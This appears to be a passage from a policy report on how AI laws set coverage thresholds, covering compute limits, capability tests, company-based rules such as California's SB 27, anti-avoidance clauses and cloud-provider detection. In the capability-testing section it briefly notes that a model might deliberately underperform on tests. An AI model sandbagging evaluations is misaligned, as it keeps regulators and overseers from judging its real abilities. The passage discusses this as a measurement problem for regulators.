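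On most estimates of the rate of progress, better methods would cancel out a tenfold reduction in the threshold after about one to two years. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends ways to update a threshold's value and, if necessary, what it measures. Casper and colleagues suggest reviews every three to six months, and Heim and Koessler suggest them at least every couple of months. California's reviews are annual and lead only to recommendations. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, legislators removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers.

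A threshold could also adjust automatically. Heim and Koessler mention the option of setting it at a tenth of the largest model's compute. Hooker suggests focusing on the top 5% to 10% of models, ranked on several measures, much as the EU defines the risk of poverty relative to median income rather than as a fixed sum.

Thresholds that adjust automatically suit a law about the most advanced models, such as the EU's, but they work badly in a law aimed at a specific dangerous ability. Each year, the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold, while the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 10. A threshold tied to the largest run could start at the compute needed for a dangerous ability and be 15 to 50 times too high a year later.

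Heim and Koessler also argue that a threshold might need to rise if tests show that the covered models are less dangerous than lawmakers feared, or if society gets better at defending itself. They therefore treat the rate of efficiency gains as an upper limit on how fast a threshold should fall. GLM-5.3 shows why regulators would need evidence before relying on this, since attackers may get access to an ability before defenders have prepared for it.

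### Testing capability and designating models

A regulator that can designate a model based on its capabilities does not need to know how the developer stayed below the threshold. Designation can therefore cover smaller, distilled and specialised models, and can also help when the threshold becomes outdated. Harned sees this as a reason why a developer might not escape the EU's rules by training a large teacher model and releasing a student model below 10^25 FLOP.

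Capability is hard to measure well. Heim and Koessler point out that testers can rarely prove that a model lacks an ability, because a slightly different prompt may reveal it. A developer could choose favourable tests or train a model to score poorly, and a model might also underperform deliberately. Testing takes expertise that many regulators lack, and it comes after most of the training.

The choice of test matters as much, because GLM-5.2 matched closed models on science questions but not at attacking software. Separate tests for each danger would be more accurate than general ones, but they need to be replaced often as models approach the maximum score.

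An early draft of California's SB 1047 covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This capability test would have continued to cover such models as better methods reduced the compute needed to train them. But developers would have had to predict a model's test results to know whether the law applied, and the legislature replaced the clause with fixed figures before passing the bill.

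Another proposal is to use effective compute, which adjusts training compute for improvements in methods. If a developer's methods were four times as efficient as those of a chosen reference year, a run of 10^25 FLOP would count as 4 × 10^25. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against it for now because researchers do not agree on how to measure efficiency. Epoch AI's range for one year's efficiency gain is 2 to 50 times. Even with a reference year only one year back, the same run could therefore count as anything from 2 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that includes California's threshold.

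Regulators could instead limit a model's loss, which directly reflects improvements in data and methods. But developers could also get around a limit on pre-training loss by accepting a worse loss and making up for it with reinforcement learning.

Capability tests therefore work better as a second stage after a compute threshold than as a replacement for it. Regulators also need a way to notice models they might need to designate. Requiring developers to submit basic test results for models above, say, 10^24 FLOP would help and involve little work. This would fit Heim and Koessler's principle that lighter duties can have lower thresholds.

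### Covering companies instead of models

A law could avoid most disputes over what counts as one model by regulating any company that spends enough on AI. Splitting a training run, shrinking a model or distilling it would not change the company's status, because the spending would still count. Casper and colleagues also mention regulating developers or families of models to avoid testing many near-identical models separately.

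Revenue is easy to check but is a poor measure of whether a company develops frontier models. A startup may raise billions of dollars and train a frontier model before it has many customers, while a large retailer may have high revenue and only small models. Research spending is closer to what regulators care about, but companies have more freedom in how they report it, and spending by a foreign company that releases open-weight models would be hard to verify.

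SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced in California on the same day as AB 1, defines a "very large frontier developer" by both spending and compute. The developer must have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over the past 12 months, including computing and staff pay, and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The spending test is much harder to meet than the compute test, and few startups would meet it.

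Besides requiring disclosure, the bill would limit the share of computing power that these companies may use for frontier research, starting April 1, 2027. It would also make them wait before using a new model to speed up that research. The bill does not yet specify the share or the length of the wait. Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation, or a percentage of worldwide revenue if that is higher.

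In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill because they want to slow AI development. They have also advised one of its co-sponsors. Their main criticism is that both limits apply only to models above 10^25 FLOP, so companies could do their research with smaller ones. They argue that progress is already fast enough for a new model below the threshold to beat the older, larger models that companies could still use during the wait. They recommend removing or revising the exemption for models below the threshold.

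The spending test has a similar gap. As Lifland and colleagues read it, the $1 billion counts only research on models above 10^25 FLOP, so a company that worked only on smaller models could spend far more without qualifying. The bill also lets each developer choose how to measure computing power, and a covered company could benefit from research that startups do with its models. These weaknesses matter more in SB 27 than they would in a disclosure law, because complying with the bill's limits would cost companies much more, which gives them a stronger reason to avoid being covered.

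A purely company-based test would close both gaps, but it would cover every model a large company makes, including harmless ones. The law could use capability tests to decide which of those models trigger the heavier duties. A company-based test would still miss a small company that distils a powerful model or improves an open one.

### A general anti-avoidance clause

Tax laws often include a general clause that lets the authorities disregard arrangements made mainly to avoid tax. A similar clause in an AI law could cover ways of evading the rules that nobody had thought of when the law passed. It would add little paperwork for most developers, but they would be less certain about which models the law covers.

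The history of the deposit-splitting offence suggests that a clause based on motive would be hard to enforce, because developers also choose smaller models to save money. The clause could also punish a developer that cut a planned training run to escape the EU's rules and reported it honestly, even though the result would be a somewhat weaker model. That would discourage developers from doing less of what the law treats as risky.

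An anti-evasion clause would be more useful if it covered only arrangements that lower the compute or parameter count while keeping the capability. It could let a regulator treat several projects as one when they follow a single development plan, without proving why the developer divided them. Itemised accounts would supply some of the evidence. But courts would need years to settle what counts as a single plan, and a threshold may be out of date by then.

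### What cloud providers could detect

Most of these remedies rely on figures from the developers themselves, which the companies that rent out computing power could help to check.

The researchers Seferis and Fist think regulators could probably detect a training run that a developer had split to stay under a threshold. Cloud providers would need to know who their customers are, keep records of large-scale use, and share enough information for someone to link parts of the same project across providers. Detection would also depend on most large training runs taking place on rented computers. Companies such as Google and Meta have their own data centres, so a regulator would need inspections or audits there.

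Distributed training could make large training runs harder to detect. Developers usually train a large model in one place because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Methods that need less communication, such as Branch-Train-Merge, which trains specialist models separately, make it more practical to spread the work over several sites. Each provider would then see a smaller part of it.

Providers can also notice large training runs much more easily than distillation. Performing 10^25 FLOP would take about 5.6 million hours on an Nvidia H100 chip running at half its peak speed, and few customers use that many hours. Generating the data for DeepSeek-R1's 32-billion-parameter student model and training the model would take about 1,200 hours, which would not stand out from the ordinary work of thousands of businesses.
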